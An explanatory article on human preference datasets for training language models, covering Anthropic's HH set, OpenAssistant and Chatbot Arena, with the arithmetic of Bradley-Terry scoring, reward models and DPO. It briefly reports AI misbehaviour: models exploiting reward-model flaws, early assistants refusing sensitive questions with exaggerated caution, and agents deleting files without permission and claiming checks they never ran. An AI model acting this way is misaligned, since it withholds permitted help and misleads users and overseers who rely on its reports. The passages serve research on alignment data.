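# Human preference datasets for training language models: open voting sites, multiply annotated sets and demographically diverse panels

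## How people's choices between answers become a training signal

A human preference dataset records which answers people prefer when a language model (a program that generates text) offers them more than one. Developers use these records late in training, once the model writes fluently, to move it towards answers that people like better. The basic unit is a comparison, in which one person reads a prompt (a question or request to the model) and two or more answers, then picks the best. Comparisons are useful for judging qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to define. Hardly anyone could write a rule for what makes advice about a sick cat helpful, but most owners could say which of two replies they would prefer. The AI company Anthropic gave roughly this reason for collecting comparisons in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*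 (2022), which introduced one of the first large public preference datasets.

Three kinds of people judge answers. Voters come to an open website, such as Chatbot Arena, on their own and vote on whatever they like. Annotators are paid, and in sets such as HelpSteer and MultiPref several of them judge the same answers. Participants belong to a sample that researchers recruit for a mix of ages, countries or other traits, as in PRISM, Community Alignment, HUMAINE and DICES. Several of these collections are for evaluating finished models rather than training new ones, but both uses share much of the arithmetic that turns votes into scores.

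### From a choice to a score

One comparison carries little information: this person, on this occasion, took answer A over answer B. Training needs a number for every answer, including answers that nobody has judged. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each answer a score and makes the chance of one answer beating another depend only on the difference between their scores. If d is A's score minus B's, then

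P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. If A wins a share p of the votes, inverting the formula gives a gap of d = ln(p / (1 − p)). Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding ten to every score changes no probability. Chess players' Elo ratings use the same curve in different units (one point of score equals about 174 Elo points), and Chatbot Arena uses the formula to rank whole models.

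A reward model extends this to answers outside the dataset. Developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The training data are triples, which Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write as a prompt x, a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. For each triple the reward model scores both answers, and training adjusts it to reduce the loss

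loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) ), with d = score of the preferred answer − score of the other

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the person's choice. It is 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points lower. If people rank K answers, each ranking yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the loss is averaged over them.

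When votes conflict, the loss is lowest at a score gap that reflects how the votes split. If one kind of answer wins 60% of its comparisons, the average loss reaches its minimum of 0.67 at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, in that answer's favour. At this gap the formula gives exactly 60%. The average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, and 0.93 at a gap of 2, where the 40% of votes that go the other way each add a large loss.

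The language model is then trained using the reward model. It writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Whether this improves the answers depends on how well the scores predict human choices. Anthropic's paper reports that a reward model trained on helpfulness data predicted people's choices in comparisons held back from training at very nearly the rates its scores implied. The same researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained language models with one and checked them with the other. The two scores rose together at first, but later the score from the reward model used for checking was lower. Past that point, the language models were exploiting flaws in the reward model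 used to train them, and a higher score no longer meant a correspondingly better answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without the separate reward model. It uses the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers and the same loss, but computes the gap from the language model itself:

d = β × [ ln(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)) ]

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, and β is a constant that sets how closely training keeps the model to that copy. DPO in effect scores an answer by how far training has raised its probability, so it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

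### Five design choices

Anyone who builds a preference dataset has to decide who judges, where the prompts come from, which candidate answers the judges see, how they record their judgements, and how to pool and release the results.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, and argue that a narrow or undisclosed selection of people can amplify bias in models trained on the data. They also cite an analysis which found that the developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their annotators were after 2022. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers and paying clients often decide which values the labels should favour, so "human preference" data from hired annotators can partly reflect the instructions they were given as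 well as their own taste.

Prompts can come from the judges themselves or from a list that the researchers fix in advance. People who write their own prompts know what they wanted, which helps them judge the answers, but researchers then can't compare different people's verdicts on the same material. The prompts also limit what researchers can learn from the votes. For example, they can learn almost nothing about how people want a model to talk about grief from votes on a thousand requests for computer code.

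Judges can choose only among the candidate answers, so if the candidates all resemble each other, the votes cannot reveal a wish for something else. The choice of candidates also affects how they rank against one another. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of people. The first group values answer 1 at 6 and answer 2 at 1, while the second values them at 3 and 9. Answer 2 has the higher average (5 against 4.5) and, if everyone votes by the Bradley-Terry formula, also wins narrowly. When a third answer is added that everyone values at 2, answer 1 beats it in 86% of votes, but answer 2 beats it in only 63%, because the first group likes answer 2 even less than answer 3. Although both groups value answers 1 and 2 as before, answer 1 now has the better record over all match-ups, and DPO on the pooled votes ranks it above answer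 2.

Judges can simply choose an answer, say how much better it is ("slightly" or "clearly"), rate answers on a scale, or give reasons in their own words. Xu and colleagues argue that bare choices tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers and that ratings preserve finer differences; they recommend collecting several kinds of judgement. A bare choice also doesn't record how strongly someone prefers an answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives another example, in which nine people in ten slightly prefer an answer that the tenth finds offensive. The nine value that answer at 1 and the tenth values it at −10, while all ten value the alternative at 0.5. On average the offensive answer is clearly worse (−0.1 against 0.5), yet it gets about 56% of the votes and DPO favours it.

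Judgements can be pooled only when a dataset is multiply annotated, meaning that several people judge the same answers. The builders can then publish a mean, a majority verdict or a merged ranking, or they can release every individual judgement, known as disaggregated labels. Most builders have collected only one judgement per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) imitated this typical practice in its experiments by randomly keeping one of the four judgements available for each pair.

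### One vote share, three situations

A made-up example shows what the last of these choices costs. A dataset contains many pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer to the same prompt, and the longer answer wins 60% of the votes. A model that looks only at length will fit a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in favour of the longer answer. At least three situations would produce that figure:

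- Every vote is a coin toss that comes up "longer" 60% of the time, whoever is voting and whatever the prompt.
- 60% of people always choose the longer answer, and the other 40% always choose the shorter one.
- Everyone agrees with everyone else. They all choose the longer answer on 60% of prompts (requests for an explanation, say) and the shorter one on the rest (requests for a single fact).

A developer ought to respond differently in each case. If votes vary at random, a mild preference for longer answers is about right. If voters fall into two camps, any single policy on length will always disappoint the same people, and a setting that users can change would serve them better. If taste depends on the prompt, a general preference for longer answers is a mistake on 40% of prompts, and the model should learn to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

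Suppose that the dataset holds one anonymous vote per pair, each from a person drawn at random. The chance that a vote goes to the longer answer is then 60% in all three situations. Ten thousand pairs yield about 6,000 wins for length in each of them, with the same random scatter around that number, and the total cannot tell them apart. Second votes can, depending on who casts them and on what:

| Situation | One vote favours the longer answer | Two people agree on the same pair | One person picks the same length on two different pairs |
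|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote is a 60/40 toss | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| 60% of people always choose the longer answer | 60% | 52% | 100% |
| Everyone chooses the longer answer on 60% of prompts | 60% | 100% | 52% |

The 52% is the chance that two independent votes match (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Collecting several votes on each pair distinguishes the situation in which taste depends on the prompt from the other two. With ten votes per pair, all ten would go to the same answer for every pair in that situation, but for fewer than one pair in a hundred in the others.

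A reward model that reads the prompts may be able to do the same with single votes. If the wording of a request shows whether it calls for an explanation or a fact, the model can learn to score longer answers much higher for explanations and much lower for facts, and then predict nearly every new vote. If the split in votes comes from coin tosses or two camps of voters instead, no model that lacks information about the voter can be right more than 60% of the time.

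Collecting more anonymous votes cannot distinguish the coin tosses from the two camps, because every pair splits around 60 to 40 in both cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. If two accounts of a population imply the same vote probabilities on every prompt, then any finite set of votes on those prompts has the same distribution under both accounts, so no statistical test on the votes can tell them apart. Anonymous votes still show which answer people prefer overall, but not the source of their disagreement.

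The solution is to link each person's votes, which requires only a random identification number. If everyone judges ten pairs, each person in the two-camp situation chooses the longer answer either ten times or never, whereas with coin tosses about nine people in ten choose it between four and eight times. Researchers can tell from these counts that two camps exist and how big they are, but not whether the people who want short answers are older, work in a particular trade or live in a particular country. To find that out, they need group labels, which are traits of each person stored with the votes. Real votes presumably mix all three situations, which makes the extra records more useful, because they help researchers estimate how much of the disagreement each situation explains.

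### The first public sets

Anthropic's HH (helpful and harmless) dataset has the sparse form whose problems the example illustrates. The company paid crowdworkers, most of them from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, to chat with its models. At each turn, the same worker wrote a message and chose between two answers from the models, and the conversation continued from the chosen answer. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for assistance and chose the more helpful answer. In the "red-teaming" task, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer, which the researchers treated as the rejected answer in training. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

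*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports 169,352 comparisons in HH, with one annotator per prompt and no disaggregated labels. The rounded figures in Anthropic's own paper add up to about 162,000. Zhang and colleagues give the number of annotators as 115, while other sources give 143. Both numbers probably come from a demographic survey that Anthropic sent to its workers. The 143 respondents were 115 people from the general pool and 28 "select" workers who received tasks regularly. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) lists only the 28 under HH and puts the 115 under a separate Anthropic red-teaming study that had 324 participants. The figures of 28, 115 and 143 count survey respondents, so none is a reliable count of the people who compared answers. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can link its responses to the votes. When Anthropic's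 researchers identified their most prolific workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

Anthropic checked its workers' writing but did not screen them for agreement. When its researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Because each pair received only one vote, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining 37% came from carelessness, differences in taste, or pairs that were hard to judge. Some of it was probably error, since workers often preferred answers containing broken web links despite instructions not to reward lies.

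The way Anthropic collected the data also affected how its models behaved. Early versions responded to any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers attributed this to the fact that a flat refusal is enough to score well on red-teaming prompts and is much easier to learn than being helpful. They also thought it was a mistake to continue red-teaming conversations from the more harmful answer, and advised others to have people choose the better answer instead.

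HH is still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses it for training and calls it a standard benchmark. Many current sets take their labels from AI models instead of people. For example, the training mix in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) has 340,025 samples from a set that GPT-4 labelled and 115,396 from the helpful part of HH.

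OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, made nearly the opposite choices a year after HH. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages, chiefly English and Spanish. Volunteers wrote the prompts and, unusually, most of the candidate answers. The reward models therefore learned from text written by people but then had to score text written by a language model. The team suspected that this partly explained why reinforcement learning improved its models on some benchmarks and not on others.

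In OpenAssistant, several volunteers ranked each group of answers (the project's published settings require three rankings), and the team merged the rankings by Tideman's method, a voting rule. The method counts how many rankers prefer each answer to each other answer. It then accepts these pairwise results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would create a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If two volunteers rank three answers A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged order is A, B, C. This order doesn't show that A beat B by two to one while B beat C unanimously. OpenAssistant collected the repeated judgements that HH lacks, but a reward model trained on the merged ranks gets no information about where the volunteers disagreed.

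In its guidelines, the project told volunteers to prioritize factual accuracy and helpfulness and to ignore their personal beliefs and the length of an answer. But the page for writing answers had a progress bar that encouraged longer ones. Of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey on the project's Discord server, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. People active on Discord that week were the most likely to respond, so the makeup of the whole group may have been different. A small number of heavy contributors supplied a large share of the data, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that these contributors' values and interests are probably over-represented in it.

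## Chatbot Arena: votes from anyone who visits

Chatbot Arena asks visitors which of two answers they prefer and lets them apply their own standards, whereas OpenAssistant gave its volunteers written guidelines on what to reward. The site began in April 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company under the name LMArena in 2025, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Its main purpose is to rank finished models, although developers also train on its votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the founders chose comparisons because it would be difficult to hold so many different people to one grading scale.

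### One battle

The site suggests no topics, so a visitor can type any prompt. Two models then answer side by side in what the site calls a battle, and the site hides their names until the visitor votes. The visitor can vote for A, vote for B, or press "tie" or "both are bad". A visitor who can't decide after one answer from each model can keep chatting with the same two until one looks better. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes the same steps as of November 2026.

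Anonymity matters because a visitor who knows that one answer comes from a famous company may vote for the company. The founders therefore used keywords to filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker. Visitors can also chat with a model of their choice or compare two named ones, but Arena doesn't count those votes in its rankings.

The "both are bad" button lets visitors reject both answers but not explain what they wanted instead. Researchers who reuse the votes have to decide how to score these rejections. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for one of the public datasets, a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or a "both bad" vote as 0.

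### Choosing the pairs and correcting for the choice

Arena turns votes into a score for each model with the Bradley-Terry formula. With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs, and many of them teach little, since nobody needs another thousand votes to learn that a leading model beats a very weak one. The 2024 system therefore preferred pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. If a pair has n votes so far and σ measures how much its results vary, the chance of showing that pair next is proportional to

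σ/√n − σ/√(n + 1)

This is the expected reduction in the error of the pair's estimated win rate, which is large for pairs with few votes and small for pairs the site has already shown often. Chiang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes. The rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate all the pairwise win rates to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The difference was much smaller for the final scores (16,400 votes against 17,200).

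Showing some pairs more often than others can change the ranking. Suppose that model X beats model Y in 55% of votes and model Z in 60%, while Y beats Z in 90%. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three figures, so the fitted scores are a compromise. If each pair has the same number of votes, Y ranks first because of its large margin over Z. If the X-Y pair has ten times as many votes as each of the other pairs, it has the most influence on the scores, and X ranks first.

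To prevent this, the founders divide each vote's weight by the probability that the site would choose that pair. In the example, a vote on X against Y then counts a tenth as much as a vote on another pair, and Y returns to the top. The correction would be unnecessary if votes followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, because every mix of pairs would then give the same scores.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the site's current rules. Every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only. Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments to protect the leaderboard's integrity and improve users' experience. In a reply to critics, Arena acknowledged that it shows the best models more often because this makes the site better to use. The company maintains that reweighting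 keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are. Reweighting does correct for the choice of pairs, but not for who visits the site or what they ask. The weights are also set to represent all pairs of models on the current list equally, so adding or retiring a model can still change the order of the others when votes don't fit the scoring formula.

The founders also gave each score a margin of error and used these margins to rank the models. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire margin lies above its own, so models with overlapping margins can share a rank.

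### Who votes

By January 2024 the site had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three each. Nobody recruits or pays these users, but they get free use of models that may otherwise cost money, and the founders counted on this to attract people. The published votes don't include the voters' age, gender, occupation or country.

Without survey data, Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" keen to try the latest models, and listed this among the study's limitations. The site was much smaller then, and the millions of people who have arrived since may be quite different. Other projects later recruited their own samples to avoid this problem. PRISM's participants ranked models differently from Arena's voters, and HUMAINE weights its participants' votes to match census figures.

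Visitors also choose whether to vote. By June 2026 the platform had more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Many of those conversations took place in modes without anonymous voting, so this ratio doesn't show how often people vote in battles. Still, people who find the difference between two answers obvious or annoying may well be more likely to vote than people who already have what they came for.

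An open site can attract spam too. The founders tried a statistical test that compares each user's votes with the usual votes on the same pairs of models and flags people whose choices are persistently odd. They ran it on 25 users who had typed gibberish or the same greeting over and over, and on 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 spammers. The founders describe this as a true positive rate of about 90%, but that is the share of flagged users who were spammers. A true positive rate is normally the share of spammers who were flagged, which was about half.

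### What they ask

Chiang and colleagues used clustering software to sort the prompts by topic and found about 600 groups, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medical questions. The largest group made up only about 1% of the total. Prompts averaged 95 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 19 in Anthropic's HH dataset, and answers averaged 269, compared with 79. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so the 2024 data mostly record reactions to a first answer and contain little about how models behave in long exchanges.

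In January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. By the summer of 2025, English had fallen to slightly more than half, according to Arena. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2024 slides that coding made up 19% of 1.5 million votes. By mid-2025, coding's share had grown substantially. The share of "hard prompts", Arena's category for demanding requests, had also grown substantially, to about a third of the total, while the shares of mathematics and creative writing had shrunk.

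Some of these trends depend on the labelling. A language model assigns prompts to categories. When Arena switched to a labelling model with a stricter standard for "instruction following", the share of prompts in that category dropped sharply, mostly because of the switch.

The mix of prompts affects the ranking because models are good at different things. The founders took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had an AI judge compare GPT-4's answers with those of Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker open model. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python, 66.7% on writing poems and 53.3% on film recommendations. If half of all prompts asked for games and half for film recommendations, GPT-4's overall win rate would be 75%, and a different mix would change that rate even if both models stayed the same. An Arena score is therefore an average over the prompts people happened to enter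 during the voting period.

### Testing the votes against experts

To test whether visitors judge well, the founders randomly drew 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, and either Llama-2-13b-chat or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, whom the paper calls experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote which. They were told to check facts with a search engine and other outside sources, and took three to five minutes per battle.

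Visitors agreed with the experts in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases. The two experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of the battles against Llama and 79.4% of those against GPT-3.5. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a single right answer. In one example, a user pasted in a multiple-choice question about plant life cycles. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option and Llama gave the same option with an explanation, so a voter could reasonably prefer either.

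Visitors agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with each other. The founders put the difference at 5 to 10 percentage points, and think it comes mostly from visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The difference averages about 14 points in the battles against Llama but about 1 point in those against GPT-3.5, where one of the experts agreed with the visitors more often than with the other expert.

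Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high when one model wins most of the time. Visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama 81.2% of the time, and the first expert did so 89.4% of the time. Two people who picked GPT-4-Turbo at those rates without reading the answers would still agree in about 75% of battles. The last column of this table shows this chance agreement for every pair of judges. The calculation treats each verdict as a win or a loss, so including ties would change the numbers somewhat.

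| GPT-4-Turbo against | Who is compared | Actual agreement | Agreement expected from win rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | Visitors and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13b | Visitors and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13b | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Visitors and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Visitors and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

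These differences are uncertain because there were so few battles. The paper is unclear about whether 160 is the total number of battles or the number for each opponent. An agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 7 points with 160 battles and nearly 10 with 80.

The test shows that visitors as a group recognise a much stronger model. It is weak evidence that any single vote is reliable, and it provides no evidence about models of nearly equal quality, where a leaderboard would be most useful. A visitor who disagrees with an expert is not always wrong, since the visitor wrote the prompt and knew what it was for.

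The kind of mistake voters make affects a ranking more than the number of mistakes. Careless votes in random directions make the models look closer together than they are, but thousands of votes can still put them in the right order. There is some sign of this narrowing in the test, where both experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo more often than visitors did. Mistakes that most visitors share do not cancel out. For example, if people tend to miss false statements in confident answers, more votes will make the scores more precise without correcting the error.

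Arena returned to this problem in July 2026, when it began offering a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Arena took a random sample of battles, extracted the claims that could be checked on the web, and had AI search agents estimate the probability that each was true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle". An answer that makes no checkable claims draws against one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. When users switch the feature on, factuality has a default weight of 25% in the ranking.

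Across more than 2 million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much people like a model and how factual it is. In ordinary text battles, about 87% of the claims were true. Most of the best-liked models lost points as the weight on factuality increased.

This fits the founders' suspicion about missed errors but doesn't prove it, because a weak correlation can have other causes. For example, a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but still loses votes, for good reason. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* also acknowledges that the checks are "very pedantic" and may not match what people find useful.

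### Follow-up votes

On 27 May 2025 the site officially launched a new interface that lets people continue a conversation after voting. After a visitor votes and sees the models' names, the site draws two new models for the next prompt. Both receive the winning answer from the previous round as part of the conversation. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model instead receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen. Arena calls a vote's position in the session its evaluation order. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, and the longest session in Arena's data had 118 votes.

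All of these votes count towards the leaderboard. Arena compared rankings based only on first votes with rankings based on all votes. Including the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model and of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

Part of the reason seems to be that models had to continue from text written by other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined much less on the second vote when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model. The same check on OpenAI's models gave mixed results. Arena suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is strong in longer conversations. This is plausible, but the people who continue after a first vote, and the tasks they continue with, probably differ from the rest. The site assigns models at random within each round, but users choose whether to start a second one.

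Heavy users have more influence on the ranking, since a session with 20 votes contributes all 20. When Arena describes its prompts, however, it counts only the first vote of each session to avoid over-representing anyone.

### What the public datasets contain

Arena has published only a small part of its votes. The first release, in July 2023, contained 33,000 conversations. The 2024 paper announced another of over 100,000 votes, each recorded with the user's conversation with two models. The 2025 release contains about 140,000 conversations according to its original announcement, while the Stanford AIMS Lab lists 128,287 items and 53 models. That release is less than 0.2% of the votes the platform had collected by mid-2026.

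The first and the latest release differ most in what they record about the voter, as shown by LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), which came from the founders' research group, and Arena's list of key fields for the 2025 set:

| | 33K release | 140K release |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | April to June 2023 | April to July 2025 |
| Links between votes | Anonymised user number | Session number and evaluation order |
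| Content | Model names, full conversations, vote, time | Model names, full conversations including earlier rounds, vote |
| Labels | Language, unsafe or toxic content | Topic category, code, length and formatting |
| Traits of the voter | None | None |

The user number makes the 33K release more useful for finding groups of voters with consistent preferences, because researchers can link one person's votes across conversations. But 33,000 conversations from just over 13,000 users is an average of about 2.5 each, and it is hard to infer a person's taste in length or tone from two or three votes. Researchers would have to rely on the minority who voted often.

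A session number links a person's votes only within one sitting, so it won't connect visits on different days. Votes within a sitting usually concern the same topic, and each round builds on the answer that won the last one, so they are poor evidence of the person's lasting preferences.

Neither release can show how much people disagree about the same answers, because practically every pair of answers has only one vote, as in HH. Visitors write their own prompts, and by Arena's count around 70% of prompts each month are new. When two people enter the same prompt, the site will probably give them different models, and even the same model may word its answer differently the second time.

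The releases are well suited to other purposes because they contain real requests in many languages, with answers from dozens of models. LMSYS suggested using the first set to study what people ask, test automatic judges and train better models. It also warned that the conversations include offensive material that developers should filter out before training.

### The platform in late 2026

The number of votes has grown from about 240,000 in January 2024 to over 3 million in April 2025 and 82 million in June 2026. The later totals also include votes on images, video, web search and other tasks, so they overstate the growth of text comparisons. The chief executive, Angelopoulos, gave the June figure in *$100M in eight months*, where he also reported more than 10 million visitors a month.

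Arena's customers now include the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations based on its users' feedback to AI developers and other businesses, and within eight months these sales were bringing in $100 million a year. In October 2026, Arena announced a $200 million investment that valued it at $3.1 billion. It also shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models on the site, which gives them data that other developers lack.

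Arena also uses the votes as training data itself. That same month, it reported using 5 million of them, together with explicit scoring rules, to improve two image-generation models. Since February 2026 it has offered Max, a service built on more than 5 million votes that sends each prompt to the model most likely to answer it well.

Comparisons are less practical when a model works for an hour on someone's files, as few people would wait for two versions of the same job and then inspect both. Arena (2026) therefore ranks agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, without pairwise votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, assigns one model at random to each session and records how the work goes. The first version used five measures:

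- whether the user finally marks a task as a success or a failure
- whether praise in the user's messages outnumbers complaints
- whether the user accepts the model's attempts to fix what they corrected
- how many further commands the model needs to recover from a failed one
- whether the model tries to use tools that don't exist

For each of the five measures, Arena compares the average result of a model's sessions with the average across all models, weighting each model equally. It then averages the five differences. Models are assigned at random, so none systematically receives easier jobs. By 13 August 2026 the ranking covered 1,793,983 sessions and 49 models. On 18 November Arena revised the measures and introduced an Agent Arena Index.

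The first three measures still depend on users' opinions, but they record satisfaction with one piece of work instead of a choice between two. They also depend on users noticing problems. For a separate Alignment Index published in October 2026, Arena drew on 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models and found cases where agents deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never performed. A user who believed such a claim could easily have pressed "approve".

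## What happens when models are trained to win votes

An Arena vote helps rank two models, but a developer can also use it as a training example. Anyone can train on the public releases, and companies with models on the site can get more data. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt visitors send it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers whose models run on someone else's servers could instead ask Arena for 20% of the data from their models' battles, including votes. Arena also shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models, and the purpose stated in its policy is "to help them improve their models". These models appear under anonymous labels until they have at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws them. Access to the data doesn't prove that a company trained on it.

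### Length and formatting

A model trained on votes will pick up whatever tends to win them, including the look of an answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a way to measure this, called style control. Style control adds four terms to the score gap d in the Bradley-Terry formula:

d = score of A − score of B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headers + γ₄ × bold

Each style term is the difference between the two answers' values on a style feature, divided by the sum of those values and then rescaled. For length, the term before rescaling is (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the answers' token counts. A difference of 20 tokens gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens.

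A logistic regression then finds the model scores and the four coefficients (the γs) that best fit all the votes. It can separate a model's score from the effects of length and formatting because the model writes more than its opponent in some battles and less in others. If the model wins more often when it writes more, the regression attributes the difference to length. Its score then estimates how often the model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

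LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has the largest effect on votes. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual for such comparisons, a one-unit advantage in length raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 56%, while the same advantage in lists raises it to just under 51%. Formatting looks more important when the regression leaves out length, presumably because longer answers tend to have more lists, headers and bold text.

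Small coefficients can still move a model a long way in the ranking, because many models have nearly equal scores. These are some of the overall ranks from August 2024:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
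| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini had ranked level with much larger ones. LMSYS announced that Llama-3.1-405B rose "substantially", but its overall rank was the same with both controls as with neither. On hard prompts it rose from fourth to third, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

The leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method on its own votes. The correction changes only the ranking, so a reward model trained on the raw votes will still learn that longer answers tend to win, unless its developers make a similar adjustment.

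It is also unclear how much of the length effect is bias. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The regression would attribute some of the votes won by the reasoning to length, and so could lower the score of a model that explains itself well. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) makes the same criticism of the 2024 analysis. It examines about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a government-backed French voting site. With 116 models, it can compare answers from the same model as well as from different ones. This helps to rule out that longer answers win only because better models write more, but a model's longer answers may also be its better ones. An experiment that varied length at random while keeping the content fixed would be more convincing, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

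### Tone

In April 2025 LMArena's researchers extended the method to tone, after noticing that newer models sounded more emotional. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and also counted emojis. With all the style features included, the coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral, −0.043 for negative and −0.003 for very negative. The coefficient for length was still much larger, at 0.238. The coefficient for emojis was almost zero (−0.004), so voters seem to have liked a cheerful tone whether or not it came with emojis.

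Without any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers beat negative ones just as often. But very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Differences in accuracy may explain this. The example given of a "very negative" answer bluntly but correctly rejects a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, while the "negative" example lectures the user about a family puzzle and then gets the puzzle wrong. If these examples are typical, some of the apparent effect of tone is due to accuracy.

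Controlling for tone as well as formatting lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's.

### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues tested whether training on Arena data improves a model's performance on the kind of questions Arena users ask. Several of them work for Cohere, a company that has entered models on Arena. They trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples. The share of examples from Arena battles differed between copies, and the rest came from Cohere's usual mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

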